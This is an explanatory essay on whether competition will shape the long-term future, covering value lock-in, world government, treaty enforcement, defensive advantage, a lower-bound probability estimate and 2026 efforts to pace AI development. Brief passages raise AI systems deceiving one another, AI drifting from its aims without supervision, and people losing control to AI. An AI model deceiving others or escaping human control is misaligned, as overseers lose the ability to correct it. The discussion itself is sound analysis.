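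Riedel also links lock-in to Bostrom's idea of a singleton, a world with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. If that agency is an AGI whose values never change, its values are locked in. A singleton could also be a world government, or a set of shared rules with effective enforcement. Without a singleton or something like it, stable values aren't enough for lock-in, because a rival with other values could take over.

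### World government

In an evolutionary future, competition takes the world somewhere almost no one would have chosen. Assadi describes three conditions that could each, in principle, prevent this: a world government, strong multilateral coordination and a strong defensive advantage.

A world government alone would have the right to use force anywhere in the world. It could ban practices that help those who adopt them but that people would regret in the long run, and punish anyone who adopted them anyway. Countries might create one by gradually giving up power to international bodies, which now have to rely mostly on rewards and weak penalties. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help if it decides they are trying to build bombs, but it has no army to stop them.

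One country might also conquer the rest if its economy sped up and theirs did not. The Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1 per cent of world output to about 15 per cent. Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration might take China or the United States from about 15 per cent to, say, 95. That looks too high, because Britain's output rose about 17-fold relative to everyone else's, and the same rise would take a country from 15 per cent to about 76.

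Even 95 per cent might not be enough, because a much poorer country with nuclear weapons can be very hard to conquer. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its weapons give it far more than a twentieth of the influence. Several countries might also speed up at about the same time, which would leave the balance of power much as it was.

History gives mixed evidence about whether a world government is likely. The largest units of organisation have grown over time, but no state has ever ruled the whole world. A world government would also have to last. If it broke up after a million years, competition could still shape life on Earth for nearly all of its remaining time.

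### Agreement without a government

Groups can sometimes restrain competition without a ruler. To avoid overfishing in the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided the sea into numbered spots. Each fisher drew lots for a starting place and moved along by one spot every day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. The fishers enforced the rules themselves. On a larger scale, countries have agreed to limit the use of CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

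Other agreements fail even when everyone is rational and would gain from them, sometimes because the parties can't prove how strong they are. For example, the United States might struggle to show that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack without revealing something that would help an enemy block the retaliation. New cryptographic methods might someday let a country prove one fact without revealing others.

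A harder problem is making promises that last. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war over some land. They could avoid the war by letting that country have 60 per cent of the land. But the extra land would make it stronger, and it could then demand the rest.

One proposed solution is for each country to hand over a large deposit that it loses if it is caught breaking the agreement. If cheating is worth $10 billion and inspectors catch half of all cheats, a deposit of more than $20 billion should make cheating unprofitable, even if countries that are caught keep their gains. But if cheating could bring control of the world, no country could afford a large enough deposit.

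Rivals might instead build machines together to enforce their treaties. They would have to trust the machines' software, which could be a mistake. In 2015 the organisers of a programming contest asked for code that seemed to check honestly whether an object was a nuclear weapon but secretly didn't. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material in it. A country could have used it to get credit for dismantling weapons it still had.

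Some people expect advanced AI systems to cooperate almost perfectly, because they could show one another their code and alter themselves to make their promises binding. Assadi doubts that anyone should be confident of this. If these systems resemble today's neural networks, they may understand their own workings little better than we understand our brains. New technology could also make deception easier.

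People might need less enforcement if they wanted more similar things. Some political disagreements are really about facts, and better evidence could settle them. People also tend to value each extra dollar less as they get richer, so a rich country may have less reason to risk a war for more wealth. But digital minds needn't share this feature of human psychology, and competition could favour those that never felt they had enough.

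### Strong defence

If defending a territory were much easier than attacking it, its inhabitants could live as they liked without agreement from anyone outside. For a long time, farmers couldn't reach some remote islands, which may be why hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean, kept their way of life. They didn't have to defeat the farmers or bargain with them, but they lost much of this protection when ships improved.

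Distance might eventually offer more lasting protection. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies so completely that nothing can travel between them. Colonists who had raced to expand and put off building cities could then build them safe from rivals in other galaxy groups, if they still wanted to. But colonists in the same galaxy could still compete with each other, so they would still need a government or an agreement to prevent it.

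### A lower bound

Assadi uses the three conditions to calculate a minimum probability for an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

To see how the formula works, take some invented figures. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that no world government forms. If none does, there is a 0.6 chance that strong coordination fails as well, and if both fail, there is a 0.7 chance that defence has no strong advantage. The chance of an evolutionary future is then at least

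0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21

The true figure could be higher, because a world government might exist and still let competition continue. If this happened in a quarter of the remaining 79 per cent of cases, the figure would rise to about 41 per cent.

The calculation makes the strong assumption that an evolutionary future is inevitable if all three conditions fail. Competition might be too weak to change much, or it might happen to favour the kind of world people wanted anyway. If an evolutionary future were only 80 per cent likely in those cases, the minimum would fall from 21 per cent to about 17. The formula also leaves out the possibility that people die out or lose control to AI first. A 10 per cent chance of that would lower the original 21 per cent to about 19.

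Assadi argues only that dismissing the possibility takes very confident beliefs, not that it has any particular probability. To get the minimum below 1 per cent, for instance, someone could give each condition an 80 per cent chance of being met if the earlier ones failed, or be almost certain that one particular condition will be met. Someone who rejects the assumption of inevitability could dismiss an evolutionary future more easily, but would need a reason to expect competition to turn out well or have little effect.

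### What escaping competition could cost

A single authority could choose badly, and there might be no one left to correct it. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, warns that a worldwide totalitarian state could be unusually stable. Its leaders would have no freer or richer neighbours to compare themselves with and could let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone. Hanson suggests that a world government might also govern worse over time because it would have no competitors.

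Making a society's values permanent would be risky even if its leaders meant well. If a slave-owning society had done so, its descendants might still own slaves. Leaders could try to avoid that outcome by making permanent only a procedure for changing values, but then they couldn't be sure which values it would produce.

An escape from competition on one planet might not last once people settled other planets. A government 1,000 light-years from a colony would hear of a rebellion there 1,000 years late, and its response would take at least another 1,000 years to arrive. It could send loyal AI systems with the first settlers, but this would work only if those systems kept their aims without supervision.

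Finnveden points out that the problem would also return whenever civilisations from different planets met. Assadi sets this possibility aside to keep the subject manageable, but it is serious. A civilisation that had given up everything ruthless but useful could be at a disadvantage against one that hadn't, unless defending was much easier than attacking.

It may also be hard to do much about this now. Assadi notes that the more we think competition controls history, the less we should expect from our own attempts to control it.

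### Slowing AI development in 2026

AI companies recently tried to restrain their own competition, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares to a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing but all would do better if everyone slowed down. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Fortune (2026). They asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, CNN reported. The signers included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside companies. The government could block dangerous training, and companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days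 before using a much stronger model to help build the next. David Sacks, who advises the president on technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets rules that suit itself. His reason, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, is that large companies can afford the costs and small ones can't. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei first called for a slowdown. Both objections are good reasons to check who would pay for the rules, but a law can benefit the company that proposes it and still make everyone safer.

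The companies signed a voluntary accord in September, but Congress had passed no new law by early December. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which would probably require a deal with China. Amodei opposes stopping altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, so competition limits how far even he is willing to slow down.
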